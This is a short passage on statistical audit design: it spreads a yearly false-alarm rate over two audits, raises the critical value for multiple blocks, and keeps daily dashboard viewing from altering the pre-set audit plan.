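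For a periodic audit, the operator fixes the dates and divides the false-alarm rate among them. Two audits a year at 2.5% each keep the yearly rate near 5% if the blocks are close to independent. With six blocks per audit, the critical value rises from 2.57 to 3.16. Between audits, the operator can look at the dashboard daily, as long as what it shows does not change the audit dates or the blocks.
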